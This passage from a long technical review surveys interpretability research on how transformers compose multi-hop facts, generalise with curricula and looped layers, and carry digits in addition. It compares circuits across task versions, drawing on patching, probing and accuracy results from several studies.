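In the proof, two imagined people, Alice and Bob, split the question. Alice has the relations and Bob has the starting person. The relations come first in the wording "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer? Answer:". Tokens in this kind of transformer can only use information from earlier tokens, so Alice can process her part without hearing from Bob. To process the last four tokens, Bob then needs the information that the attention heads would bring over from Alice's part.

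The proof assumes that where the heads attend doesn't depend on the starting person. Alice can therefore prepare one vector for each head, layer and final token, which makes 4HL vectors of pd bits each, or 4LpdH bits in total. Bob can then answer for any starting person, so Alice's message must distinguish every mapping that a chain of k relations can produce. The proof uses two relations whose chains produce at least 1.5^k different mappings. Telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LpdH ≥ k/2, and rearranging gives the bound.

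For GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers, the denominator is 8 × 16 × 768 × 12 = 1,179,648. With four hops, the bound requires about 0.0000034 layers. It would require a second layer only if the number of hops, k, passed 1.18 million. The proof also requires at least k + 2 entities, so in a world of 500 people it covers at most 498 hops, too few for the bound to require a second layer.

Alice has to communicate one of the 160,000 combinations that four hops with 20 relations allow, which takes 18 bits. A single layer in this calculation can carry nearly 590,000 bits. The theorem describes how depth and width trade off as k becomes very large, but it cannot explain why the network spread four lookups over several layers. It also leaves open whether the bound would hold if attention could depend on the starting person.

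The better evidence on depth is experimental. In what they call preliminary tests, Yao and colleagues trained shallower networks on the smaller world, with enough data for the 12-layer model to succeed. Accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

| Task | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| Three hops | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| Four hops | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

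The models needed one more layer for each added hop to pass 90 per cent. This is consistent with the models doing a sequence of lookups, but the shallower networks could also have failed because training did not find a solution that exists, or because they had fewer weights in total.

### Learning from easy to hard, in theory

A network can in principle use far fewer layers than steps. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied k-fold composition, a task that combines facts in the input with facts the network has to store. In their example, the input includes the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the question is what day John plays. The input doesn't link quarterback to football, so the network must have stored that link. In the formal version, both kinds of link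 are permutations of N elements, so no two elements lead to the same one. To answer, the network must apply k stored permutations and k from the input, alternating between the two.

They prove that log₂k + 1 layers are enough for k steps when k is a power of two. The first layer works out each step separately for every possible starting element. Each later layer joins neighbouring stretches of steps, so the number of steps each stretch covers doubles from one to two, then four, then eight. This method uses three layers for four steps and five layers for 16.

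This is consistent with the bound of Yao and colleagues, which has the width of the network in its denominator, because the doubling method needs a very wide network. With four steps and 100 elements, the construction uses 400 input tokens and vectors of 2,000 numbers, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. The doubling method has to work out the later steps for every element that might come up, whereas a hop-by-hop method follows only one. In the questions about Jennifer, a network using doubling would have to represent "the teacher of the instructor of" as a complete mapping before it had identified who the question was about. At two to four hops, the two methods would differ by only a layer or two, so the patching results are better evidence for hop-by-hop lookup than the number of layers a network needs.

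Wang, Nichani and colleagues also analyse how hard the task is for learners that rely on averages over the data. These learners are a standard simplified model of gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. If such a learner is trained only on the hardest questions, either its running time or the number of examples must grow exponentially with k. This is because a network that has most of the stored links right but one permutation wrong still gives answers that look random, so partial progress produces no useful training signal.

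The theorem describes how the resources needed to train on hard cases alone grow with k, so it does not rule out such training. For small k, researchers may be able to supply enough, as Yao and colleagues did with 2 million four-hop questions, although their training text also stated every fact on its own, which amounts to one-hop practice. In a small experiment by Wang, Nichani and colleagues, a standard transformer did not learn four-fold composition from four-fold examples alone, but another learned it from a mixture of one-, two- and four-fold examples. The experiment tested only one setting, and more data or training might have helped the first transformer.

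The theory is much more favourable when training includes easier examples. The researchers prove that a curriculum of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps needs only polynomially many examples, and that training on all the lengths at once also works. The layers still learn in order when the lengths are mixed, because a layer receives no useful training signal until the layer below it works.

This is literally extension, since each stage adds a layer that combines the outputs of the one before. But the proof assumes a favourable network. The researchers fixed in advance what each attention layer copies, to match the known solution, and gave each length its own output. This may be why mixing works so well in their theory but helped so little in the four-hop experiment, where the network had to learn the whole arrangement itself. The mixed set in that experiment was not short of easier questions,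 which made up more than half of it at the budget where the curriculum succeeded.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, point out that earlier curriculum theory applies to networks trained from scratch. They study models that already have general abilities and learn to write out longer reasoning, and they explain the benefit of a curriculum by how rarely such a model produces a correct chain. Suppose each step has 10 plausible continuations and only one is right. A model that guesses will find a correct five-step chain about once in 100,000 tries. If it masters one step at a time, each stage takes about 10 tries, for a total of about 50. This explains how a curriculum can reduce the number of tries without any claim about circuits, so a gain from a curriculum is not in itself evidence of extension.

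### Running the same layers again

The weight-sharing transformers of the previous section, which repeat the same layers, are also called recurrent-depth or looped transformers. In these models, every hop can use the same stored copy of a fact, so they are a good place to look for reuse.

Kohli and colleagues trained such networks on longer chains as well as on two-hop questions. Their curriculum added a hop each time the network reached 95 per cent accuracy on unseen questions of the current length. One network took more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops. After that, each extra hop took fewer than 8,000 steps, up to 22 hops. When the researchers trained a network that had reached 20 hops only on 21-hop questions, it passed 90 per cent accuracy after as few as 50 steps. This speed suggests that the network was not learning a new mechanism for each length.

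The looped networks could also answer questions with more hops than they had practised. After practice on up to 12 hops, a network trained with eight repetitions of its layers could answer 19-hop questions, but only if it was allowed more repetitions. A network trained with six repetitions reached 14 hops. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers did not go beyond the lengths they had practised. Too many repetitions made many of the looped networks less accurate, even on questions they had already solved. Their results also varied widely between runs with a standard choice of starting weights.

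In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined two kinds of looped transformer trained on up to 11 hops. The first repeats its layers as many times as the length of the input requires, and receives the input again on every pass. It keeps the current entity at a single position at the end of the question, while its attention moves to the next relation with each pass. In the second, which follows the design of Kohli and colleagues, the entity moves along the question, so the position of the seventh relation comes to hold the seventh entity.

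In the second kind of network, the researchers replaced the activation at the twelfth relation with one from a question with a different starting point. In 56 per cent of cases, the next position held the entity that the replacement implied. The network had never been trained on that hop, yet it applied the right relation to an entity from another question. Similar swaps worked in the first kind of network. This is stronger evidence of reuse than a drop in the right answer's probability, and it makes these networks the best-supported case among the small models.

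An entity could also be present in the activations but no longer usable. In the second kind of network, Liang and colleagues could still read an entity correctly in 97 per cent of cases after some extra passes, but the network's probability for the correct next entity had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04. When they added the average difference between newly computed and older activations, the probability recovered to 0.70. A probe would have found the same information before and after this change.

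On very long chains, the signals that prepare an entity or relation for the next step become weaker, and the networks rarely recover from a mistake. If each hop has a 2 per cent chance of error and errors are permanent, a network completes 11 hops correctly in 80 per cent of cases but 50 hops in only 36 per cent. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply on longer tasks even though the network still relies on the same mechanism.

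### Correct answers without the intended steps

A network can do well on longer chains without following every hop. In an earlier version of Kohli and colleagues' data, networks trained on up to 40 hops did well even at 80, but patching on a 60-hop question showed that only the last few relations affected the answer. When a relation can map several entities to the same one, chains from different starting points merge, so the last few relations may nearly determine the answer. The researchers removed this shortcut by making every relation a permutation. Yao and colleagues did not require permutations, but changing the first bridge entity in their network altered the answer, so the network was not relying on the last relations alone.

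Liang and colleagues found the same kind of gap on arithmetic chains, in which each step multiplies the current number by a new one, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. Suppose the fixed number is 50 and the next multiplier is 10. Then 3 becomes 31, and 8 becomes 81, which leaves a remainder of 31. Since both give the same result, a network can get this step right without distinguishing 3 from 8. On tasks like this, the networks often answered longer chains correctly even though many of the earlier numbers could not be read from their activations. On tasks that never merge two states, the networks of the first kind that succeeded showed a much more complete sequence of steps.

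The examples that accompany a hard problem can also change how a network solves it. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) placed the curriculum inside each input. The task was to find the remainder when b^(a^x) is divided by 59, with a and b unknown. With a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, for example, 2³ is 8 and 6⁸ leaves a remainder of 4. One network saw inputs with examples of a^x, then of b^x, and then of the combined task. Another saw the same kinds of examples, but never simple and combined ones in the same input.

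Both networks reached high accuracy, although the one with the curriculum made fewer mistakes. Probes could read the intermediate values during the combined task only in that network. The researchers then gave it simple examples for one pair of numbers followed by combined examples for another pair. It failed, as expected if it was building its answers from the simple parts. When the training inputs had contained many combined examples and few simple ones, the network did slightly better on the mismatched examples, and probes found the intermediate values mainly at the first combined question. The researchers conclude that networks can mix the two strategies to different degrees. Accuracy on the combined task would not reveal this.

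Learning a new skill can also temporarily disrupt an older one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained networks to continue number sequences, such as ones where each number is the sum of the previous two. The networks had to work out which of several rules a sequence followed, sometimes with numbers missing. When the researchers added a second rule, accuracy on the first fell, then recovered as training continued on both. With this curriculum, a four-layer network eventually learned 10 rules, while networks trained on all the rules together learned four at most.

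During such a dip, the network may be damaging its old mechanism and rebuilding it, or it may have kept the mechanism but temporarily stopped using it in the right cases. Chen and colleagues tracked accuracy through the dip but did not patch the network at that point, so either is possible. Their rules are also alternatives, not steps in a chain. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the idea that a curriculum simply stacks new parts on old ones. The networks also found shortcuts. If each number is the sum of the previous three, it also equals twice the previous number minus the one four places back, and some networks learned this version first.

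A learned mechanism may also fail on facts that were presented differently in training. As the previous section described, ordinary transformers could not use a fact in the second hop unless they had seen it there in training. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, solved this without adding any two-hop questions about the held-out facts. They repeated each fact with a placeholder in front, which moved it to the position that the second hop normally occupies. The network then learned to combine the held-out facts correctly. This worked only if they repeated the familiar facts in the same way and included two-hop questions about them in the training data. They suggest that the shared format connects the held-out facts to the existing mechanism. The results fit this explanation, but the evidence comes from accuracy, not patching.

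### What synthetic tasks leave out

These experiments isolate the number of hops by removing almost all other variation. Names are single tokens, questions follow a fixed template, and the relations in a question are equally common. The network has little to learn besides the facts and how to chain them, so it may form a tidier mechanism than it would if its layers also had to support thousands of other skills. With real questions, a model also knows some facts better than others, and some answers appear directly in its training text. Yao and colleagues tested at most four hops and note that realistic questions of that length are hard to collect along with all the facts behind them.

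Layers do not always specialize in the same way, even among synthetic tasks. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, trained networks on sequences generated by nested grammar rules. When rules had to be applied in a new setting, attention distinguished most strongly between levels of the grammar in the first layer of networks that read from left to right, and in the last layer of networks that could see the whole sequence. The differences developed in three phases, with a fast rise early on, a plateau, and slower changes as the networks began to handle new combinations. Liu measured how much attention varies with grammatical structure, which shows where the layers differ but not whether the networks' answers depend on those differences.

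Evidence from models with broader training is less clear. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that a curriculum followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, produced the largest gains on combined tasks. The circuits for those tasks also had the largest share of components outside the circuits for the simpler tasks. This pattern fits extension, but it depends on just two curriculum conditions, and the paper presents it as a direction rather than a measured effect. In larger pretrained models, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that entities from later hops can become readable in earlier layers than the bridge entities that should lead to them.

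## Addition with longer numbers: one skill followed across difficulty levels

The networks in the last two sections learned from data that researchers had designed for one task, but a language model learns addition from general text, along with many other skills. Addition is still a convenient skill to follow in such a model, because researchers know the correct procedure and can lengthen the numbers one digit at a time.

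Addition is harder when the columns depend on each other. In 347 + 231 = 578, each column can be added on its own: 7 + 1 = 8, 4 + 3 = 7 and 3 + 2 = 5. In 147 + 255 = 402, the units add up to 12, so 1 carries to the tens. The tens digits add up to 9, and the carry makes that 10, which sends another 1 to the hundreds in a cascading carry. People adding on paper work from right to left, so each carry is ready when they need it, but a language model writing from left to right has to produce the 4 before it has written the tens and units digits.

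### Many narrow rules for short sums

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four fully trained models answer prompts such as "226 – 68 =". For their main model, Llama3-8B, they used numbers up to 1,000, each a single token. With activation patching, they found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, where feed-forward blocks in the middle and late layers produce the answer.

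About 200 neurons in each of these blocks, or 1.5 per cent, were enough. Most of them respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the two numbers is in a certain range, or when the answer leaves a particular remainder. No single pattern picks out 158, but many neurons each raise its score a little, and together they make it the top answer. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They also found it at early training checkpoints, so it does not seem to have replaced an earlier mechanism, which is what happens in grokking.

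Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found more order in the same kind of model. They looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes sums by their digits in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They then ran 347 + 231 = 578 with the units neurons set to their values from 261 + 512 = 773. If the units have their own circuit, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, such interventions produced exactly the predicted answer in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. The rates in the 70-billion-parameter version were about half as high. The groups of neurons were also large, averaging 60 per cent of each layer in the smaller model, so these circuits are much looser than one would expect from the 200 neurons per layer.

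The two findings may describe the same mechanism, because the narrow rules could be the parts of each column's circuit. In a small exploratory check, Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for answers between 900 and 999 in the hundreds group and one for even answers in the units group.

These experiments mostly used sums without carries. When the researchers copied in the units neurons' activations from a sum with a carry, 347 + 415 = 762, the answer moved mainly towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, and much less towards 582, which includes the carry. The model seems to handle carries elsewhere. This would fit extension, with a carry mechanism added to the column circuits, but the researchers did not locate such a mechanism.

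### Sixty-four combinations of length

Sun studied addition in gemma-2-2b as the numbers grew longer. Each of the two numbers had one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of length. Every prompt began with three worked examples.

Sun kept the ablation score of every connection, not only the highest ones, and calls the full set of scores a soft circuit. For each pair of length combinations, Sun then ranked the connections by score and measured how well the two rankings agreed, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Combinations linked by correlations of at least 0.6 formed roughly five families:

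| Family | Example (digits in each number) |
|---|---|
| Equal lengths | 7 and 7 |
| Lengths that differ by one | 6 and 7 |
| First number longer | 8 and 2 |
| Second number has one digit | 8 and 1 |
| Second number longer | 2 and 7 |

The number of families depends on the threshold. There is one family at 0.4 and there are 64 at 1, with most of the splitting between 0.58 and 0.79. The first split, at just over 0.5, separated sums with a longer first number from sums with a longer second number. A map of the soft circuits that uses no threshold showed similar groups, so the families are not just a product of the threshold.

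Accuracy differed between the same families. Sun tested the model on 1,000 sums of each kind. The order of the numbers doesn't change a sum, but the model did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy also dropped steeply between neighbouring kinds of sum in different families, such as from two six-digit numbers to a six-digit and a seven-digit number.

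Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly. Sun attributes this to small errors adding up. If the model gets a single-digit sum right 95 per cent of the time, and a two-digit sum takes four such steps, its accuracy should be 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. Curves of this general shape fitted two of the families almost perfectly. However, each fit used at most eight points and had three adjustable parameters, one of which set how fast accuracy fell. The fits therefore support a smooth decline but do not show that the model is repeating single-digit sums.

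Sun describes a "potential causal link" between circuit changes and failures. The results are consistent with one, but Sun did not alter a circuit to see whether accuracy changed, and the way digits pair up could explain both. Gemma models read numbers one digit at a time. When two numbers have equal lengths, the first digit of one pairs with the first digit of the other, but in 1,234,567 + 89 the model has to pair the digits differently. That could change the circuit and also make mistakes more likely, without either causing the other. Some kinds of sum may also be rarer in the training text. It is even possible that failures affect the measured circuits. Sun averaged over samples of each kind of sum, whereas Nikankin and colleagues used only problems that the model answered correctly, so Sun's circuits for the harder kinds may partly describe failed calculations.

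Another of Sun's experiments shows that a change of circuit does not always reduce accuracy. The model phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions such as "not (True)". Adding parentheses changed its soft circuits, both for expressions that contained only "not" and for those that also contained "and". Accuracy fell by 40 per cent on the expressions with only "not" but held steady on those with "and". Parentheses can change the meaning only when "and" is present, so it makes sense for the model to process the two versions differently in that case.

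A direct test on addition would be to train the model to use the same circuit for both orders of the numbers, then check whether the accuracy gap closes. Sun suggests this kind of training but did not try it. Sun also did not test transfer between lengths, and acknowledges that different rankings need not mean different algorithms.

### Looking one column ahead

A model can also fail on harder sums because it keeps using the same mechanism. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose that Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B produce each digit by adding up its column and checking only the next column to the right for a carry.

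When adding two numbers, checking the next column to the right is usually enough to determine the carry. If the digits in that column add up to 8 or less, it cannot produce a carry, even if it receives one. If they add up to 10 or more, it always does. If they add up to 9, it produces a carry only if it receives one. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the hundreds digit must be 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so a model that doesn't use the units cannot determine whether the hundreds digit is 3 or 4.

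Baeumel and colleagues tested this on five sets of 100 sums each. The table gives accuracy on the first digit of the answer, in per cent:

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100 | 100 |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100 | 99 |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100 | 99 |
| Tens make 9, carry cascades | 246 + 155 | 77 | 81 |
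| Tens make 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71 | 86 |

The last row is the most informative. These sums involve no carrying, yet both models did much worse on them than on sums with an ordinary carry. Probes gave similar evidence. Just before Mistral and Gemma wrote the first digit, probes could identify the units digit of the answer less than 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

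The models still did better than the shortcut predicts on the last two rows, where guessing would be right only half the time. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the shortcut should get 97.4 per cent of first digits right on ordinary sums, close to the 95 to 98 per cent they measured. But they treat 9 as one of 19 equally likely totals, when two random digits add up to 9 in 10 per cent of cases. A model that guessed in those cases would therefore be right about 95 per cent of the time overall. Gemma reached 97 per cent, and 98 per cent with a worked example in the prompt, so it must be using some information from beyond the next column.

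Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account that allows for this. They studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers, and suggest that the model estimates the carry as a graded quantity:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the total in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 147 + 252, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so the carry is 0. If the model's estimate of Φ includes a small random error, the model will often get the carry wrong in these two cases, but it should rarely do so for 147 + 293, where Φ is 1.40. Each further column counts for a tenth as much as the one before, so the error soon outweighs the contribution of distant columns, and the model behaves almost as if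 it used only the next column to the right.

Wen and colleagues mapped the last layer's activations and found that sums lay along continuous paths, roughly in order of Φ. Wrong answers clustered at the boundaries between regions for consecutive digits, and the researchers could correct some of them by comparing the outputs of different probes on the same activations. This is good evidence that the activations contain a graded carry, but weaker evidence that the answer depends on it.

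Sums such as 149 + 259 and 145 + 255 could distinguish the two accounts. In both, the tens digits add up to 9 and a carry cascades, so they should be equally hard for a strict one-column lookahead. But Φ is 1.08 in the first and exactly 1.00 in the second, so a noisy estimate should fail more often on the second.

When more numbers are added together, the next column becomes a less reliable guide to the carry. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so a total ending in 7, 8 or 9 leaves the column's own carry uncertain, which happens 30 per cent of the time with random digits. Without a worked example, Gemma's accuracy on complete answers fell from 96.5 per cent for two three-digit numbers to 37.6 per cent for four. Baeumel and colleagues found that the shortcut predicted the models' accuracy on the first digit well, although the models did somewhat worse than predicted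 on sums of eight or more numbers.

Llama-3-8B writes up to three digits as a single token, and it made almost no mistakes on the five sets in the table. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when a cascade crossed from one token to the next. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, for example, the model has to write "223" first, but the last digit of that token depends on a carry from the tens that passes through the hundreds. Llama-3-8B can therefore resolve a cascade when it produces all the affected digits at once, but not reliably when the carry comes from digits in the next token.

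The lookahead limit is a case of models reusing a mechanism on harder sums where it fails. The shortcut takes little computation and works for most two-number sums. It can also make accuracy decline gradually as the numbers get longer. Suppose a model settles four out of five undecided columns correctly. One column in ten is undecided, so each column adds a 2 per cent risk of error. Two eight-digit numbers have seven columns where this matters, so the model would get about 87 per cent of sums right (0.98⁷). A smooth decline like the ones within Sun's families can therefore occur without a change of mechanism. Baeumel and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters, and leave open whether larger ones look further ahead.

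### When length is not what makes a task hard

The sum 11,111,111 + 22,222,222 is easier than 147 + 255, despite being longer, because it requires no carrying. Sorting sums by length, as Sun did, therefore mixes easy sums with hard ones. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, separated length from carrying by changing the base in which numbers are written.

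The task was one step of the Collatz sequence, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. Small transformers, trained from scratch, read the digits of n and wrote the digits of the result. In some bases, when a digit is multiplied by 3, the outgoing carry never depends on the incoming carry. For example, tripling the digit 4 in base 6 and adding an incoming carry of 0, 1 or 2 gives 12, 13 or 14, which all contain two sixes, so the outgoing carry is always 2. In base 8, the digit 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, which contain one, two and two eights, so the outgoing carry does depend on the incoming one. A row of such digits can pass a change all the way along the number, as a row of nines does in ordinary addition.

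Carries are independent in this way whenever the base is divisible by 3. Before training, Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted that these bases would need fewer examples, even when their numbers are longer. The table shows how many different training numbers the networks needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on unseen ones:

| Base | Digits needed to write 200,000 | Outgoing carry can depend on incoming carry | Training numbers needed |
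|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | No | about 410 |
| 12 | 5 | No | about 1,700 |
| 24 | 4 | No | about 2,000 |
| 16 | 5 | Yes | about 5,500 |
| 8 | 6 | Yes | about 6,200 |
| 2 | 18 | Yes | about 7,300 |

Numbers are longer in base 6 than in base 8, but the networks needed only about a fifteenth as much training data in base 6. When the rule changed to 5n + 1, the advantage moved to bases 10 and 20, as the carry explanation predicts, and networks in base 6 needed around 10,000 training numbers. Multiples of 3 are therefore not simply easier bases. With too little training data, the networks in bases 8 and 16 also made more mistakes on numbers with longer runs of digits that pass a carry along.

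With enough data every base reached full accuracy, so in this task the carries affected how much data a network needed but not its final accuracy. Carries do not fully explain the differences in data needed, since base 24 required about five times as much as base 6. The study also measured accuracy and data rather than circuits, and its task was not plain addition. Still, it shows that longer inputs are not necessarily harder, so researchers testing whether a mechanism changes with difficulty should vary the carries as well as the length.

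Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that a probe could perfectly read a base-8 number's remainder after division by 16 from an untrained network, because the last two digits of the input determine it. A probe could read even the first digit of the answer 85 per cent of the time from an untrained network, compared with 99.5 per cent from a trained one. Probing results on arithmetic are therefore hard to interpret without an untrained network for comparison.

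### Models trained to carry

The lookahead problem disappears if the model writes the units first. As *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains, each carry can then be read from the column just written. In 147 + 255, the model writes 2, then 0. The tens digits add up to 9, so the 0 means that a carry came from the units and another goes to the hundreds, whereas a 9 would have meant no carry. However long the cascade, each digit depends only on its own column and the one before, so the same local rule works for numbers of any length.

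In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) used this order to extend a small transformer from 16-digit to 100-digit sums. They first trained it on two million correct examples with up to 16 digits. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums one digit longer, and the researchers trained it on those answers together with the earlier data. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits, although the researchers never supplied correct answers for sums longer than 16 digits.

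The ordinary order was harder. Starting from ten digits, the model began to deteriorate after a few rounds because it was training on its own wrong answers. Many of these were too short, so the researchers discarded any answer noticeably shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, they kept accuracy above 98 per cent up to 70 digits without checking any answers for correctness. These results are compatible with the model reusing a mechanism at each new length, but Lee and colleagues did not look inside the network, and each round changed its weights.

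Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, used related tasks instead. They trained transformers on units-first addition with up to 16 digits, alongside two tasks with up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking where the carries fall. Some of the networks could then add numbers of up to about 32 digits, which networks trained on addition alone could not. Training on longer subtraction problems also helped. Training on a task that only required copying the first number did not, so the benefit did not come from seeing longer inputs. However, results varied widely between networks that differed only in their starting weights, and accuracy on the longer sums rose and fell during training.

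Cai and colleagues also disabled each attention head in turn and measured how much this hurt addition and subtraction. At the checkpoints where addition extended to the longest numbers, the two tasks tended to depend on the same heads. This is consistent with reuse but, as with Sun's families, it is a correlation. Training on general text may also help models add longer numbers. When the researchers gave successive checkpoints of a small language model, SmolLM-360M, the same extra training on short sums, the later checkpoints did better on longer ones.

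The best evidence of an explicit carry comes from multiplication. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply numbers of up to four digits without writing intermediate steps. They trained three networks with a space between digits, as in "0 1 2 3", and these got between 78 and 89 per cent of answers exactly right. The only network they trained without spaces got 1 per cent. Three networks against one is an uneven comparison, but the gap is too large to put down to ordinary variation between runs.

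A network predicts each digit from the vector at the token before it. Without spaces, that token is another digit, so the same vector has to represent one digit and prepare the next. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space lets the network prepare the next digit at a token that doesn't also have to represent one. They did not test this against other explanations, such as the extra tokens allowing more calculation.

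In the successful networks, the vector at each space contained the incoming carry, which in multiplication can be as large as 30. The possible values lay in order around a ring. The researchers then patched this vector between problems that had the same total in one column but different carries. For the thousands digit, patching after the fifth of six layers changed the digit to the one the new carry implied in 84 per cent of cases. For some other columns patching worked only partly, and in two of them the carry first formed at a neighbouring space. Because the paired problems had the same column total, the test does not show whether the vector holds the carry itself or the total with the carry already added.

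Satariyan and colleagues see no conflict between their results and the narrow rules found in finished language models, because those models' training never required a systematic carry. The figures on lookahead support this. In a sum of two numbers with random digits, the next column alone determines whether there is a carry nine times out of ten, so a model that looks only one column ahead makes few errors for training to correct. By contrast, the researchers deliberately filled the multiplication networks' training set with problems involving many carries. Number format also affects how far ahead a model has to look. A model that writes the units first doesn't have to look ahead at all. With three-digit tokens, a model has to predict carries between tokens instead of between single digits.

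The small networks are also a different size from language models and learned little besides arithmetic, among other differences, so the contrast cannot show that data and format are the whole explanation. Baeumel and colleagues propose further training already trained models on sums that require a longer lookahead. Patching a model before and after this training could show whether it keeps the shortcut and adds to it, or learns a separate way to carry.

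## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Sun found several families of circuits for adding numbers of different lengths, but could not tell whether they carried out different algorithms. Most claims that a model reuses or replaces a mechanism have the same weakness because they rely on comparing circuits. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what such comparisons show. Rai and colleagues found that circuits for different versions of one task often work badly on each other's examples, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with largely different connections did the same computation.

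### Transfer between versions of one task

Rai and colleagues used four tasks. In the first, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the second, it reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. The other two are addition and continuing a repeated sequence of names. They wrote 32 versions of these tasks, varying the complexity (such as the number of people or boxes), syntax (such as the order of the names, or which box the question is about) or domain (such as "Person X" instead of a first name).

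For each version, they extracted a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5 per cent of the model's connections. They then tested it on 200 prompts from another version. If f(i, j) is the faithfulness of version i's circuit on version j's prompts, the shortfall is

Δ = f(j, j) − f(i, j)

A transfer counts as failed when the shortfall is larger than the choice of test prompts could easily explain. Across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of versions, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

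Some shortfalls were large. When a prompt listed eight boxes and asked Qwen about the last one, the last-box circuit scored 0.93 and the first-box circuit only 0.27. But on questions about the first box, the last-box circuit scored 1.22. The first-box circuit's score on those questions was 0.80 in the paper's full results, though the main text gives it as 0.93.

The failures in both directions are spread unevenly over the three kinds of change:

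| What differs between the versions | Pairs tested | Pairs that fail in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 61 | 1 |
| Syntax | 70 | 3 |
| Domain | 5 | 3 |

The one complexity pair, in Llama, compares two harder versions, one with three people and one with an added remark about Mary being on the phone. No simple version failed in both directions with a harder one, so these tests contain no clear case of replacement as a task becomes more complex. Using letters instead of names did cause failures in both directions in all three models, although the models still got at least 99.8 per cent of those prompts right.

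The clearest results on complexity come from adding a third person. Mary, John and Sam go to the store, two of them give someone a drink, and the model has to name the third. The table gives faithfulness:

| Model | Two-person circuit on three-person sentences | Three-person circuit on three-person sentences | Three-person circuit on two-person sentences | Two-person circuit on two-person sentences |
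|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

In all three models, the circuit for the harder sentences also works on the easier ones, but the circuit for the easier sentences does not work as well on the harder ones. Results on the other tasks vary. In Llama, the circuits for two-number and three-number sums both scored 0.93 on two-number sums and 0.90 on three-number sums. In all nine comparisons of repeated sequences, the circuits transferred in both directions.

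More complex versions of a task are not always harder. Qwen chose the right object 68 per cent of the time with two boxes but 98 per cent with five.

### What one-way transfer can mean

If the circuit for a harder task also performs an easier one, this suggests that the harder task's mechanism extends the easier one's. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, found cases that can naturally be read this way. They trained a small transformer on ten operations on strings of symbols, using a dataset that Hupkes and colleagues had designed for studying composition, and found a circuit for each operation. The circuit for "repeat", which writes a string twice, copied strings correctly 90 per cent of the time, but the circuit for "copy" never completed a "repeat" task correctly. Likewise, the circuit for "echo", which copies a string and writes its last symbol again, got 83 per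 cent of "copy" tasks right, while the "copy" circuit got no "echo" tasks right.

Repeating a string means copying it twice, so the model may well use its copying mechanism for both tasks. Mondorf and colleagues also combined the components of related circuits into new circuits for tasks that the originals did not cover. But a transfer test shows only what a circuit can do when everything outside it is disabled. Even if the "repeat" circuit can copy strings, the full model may normally copy them in another way.

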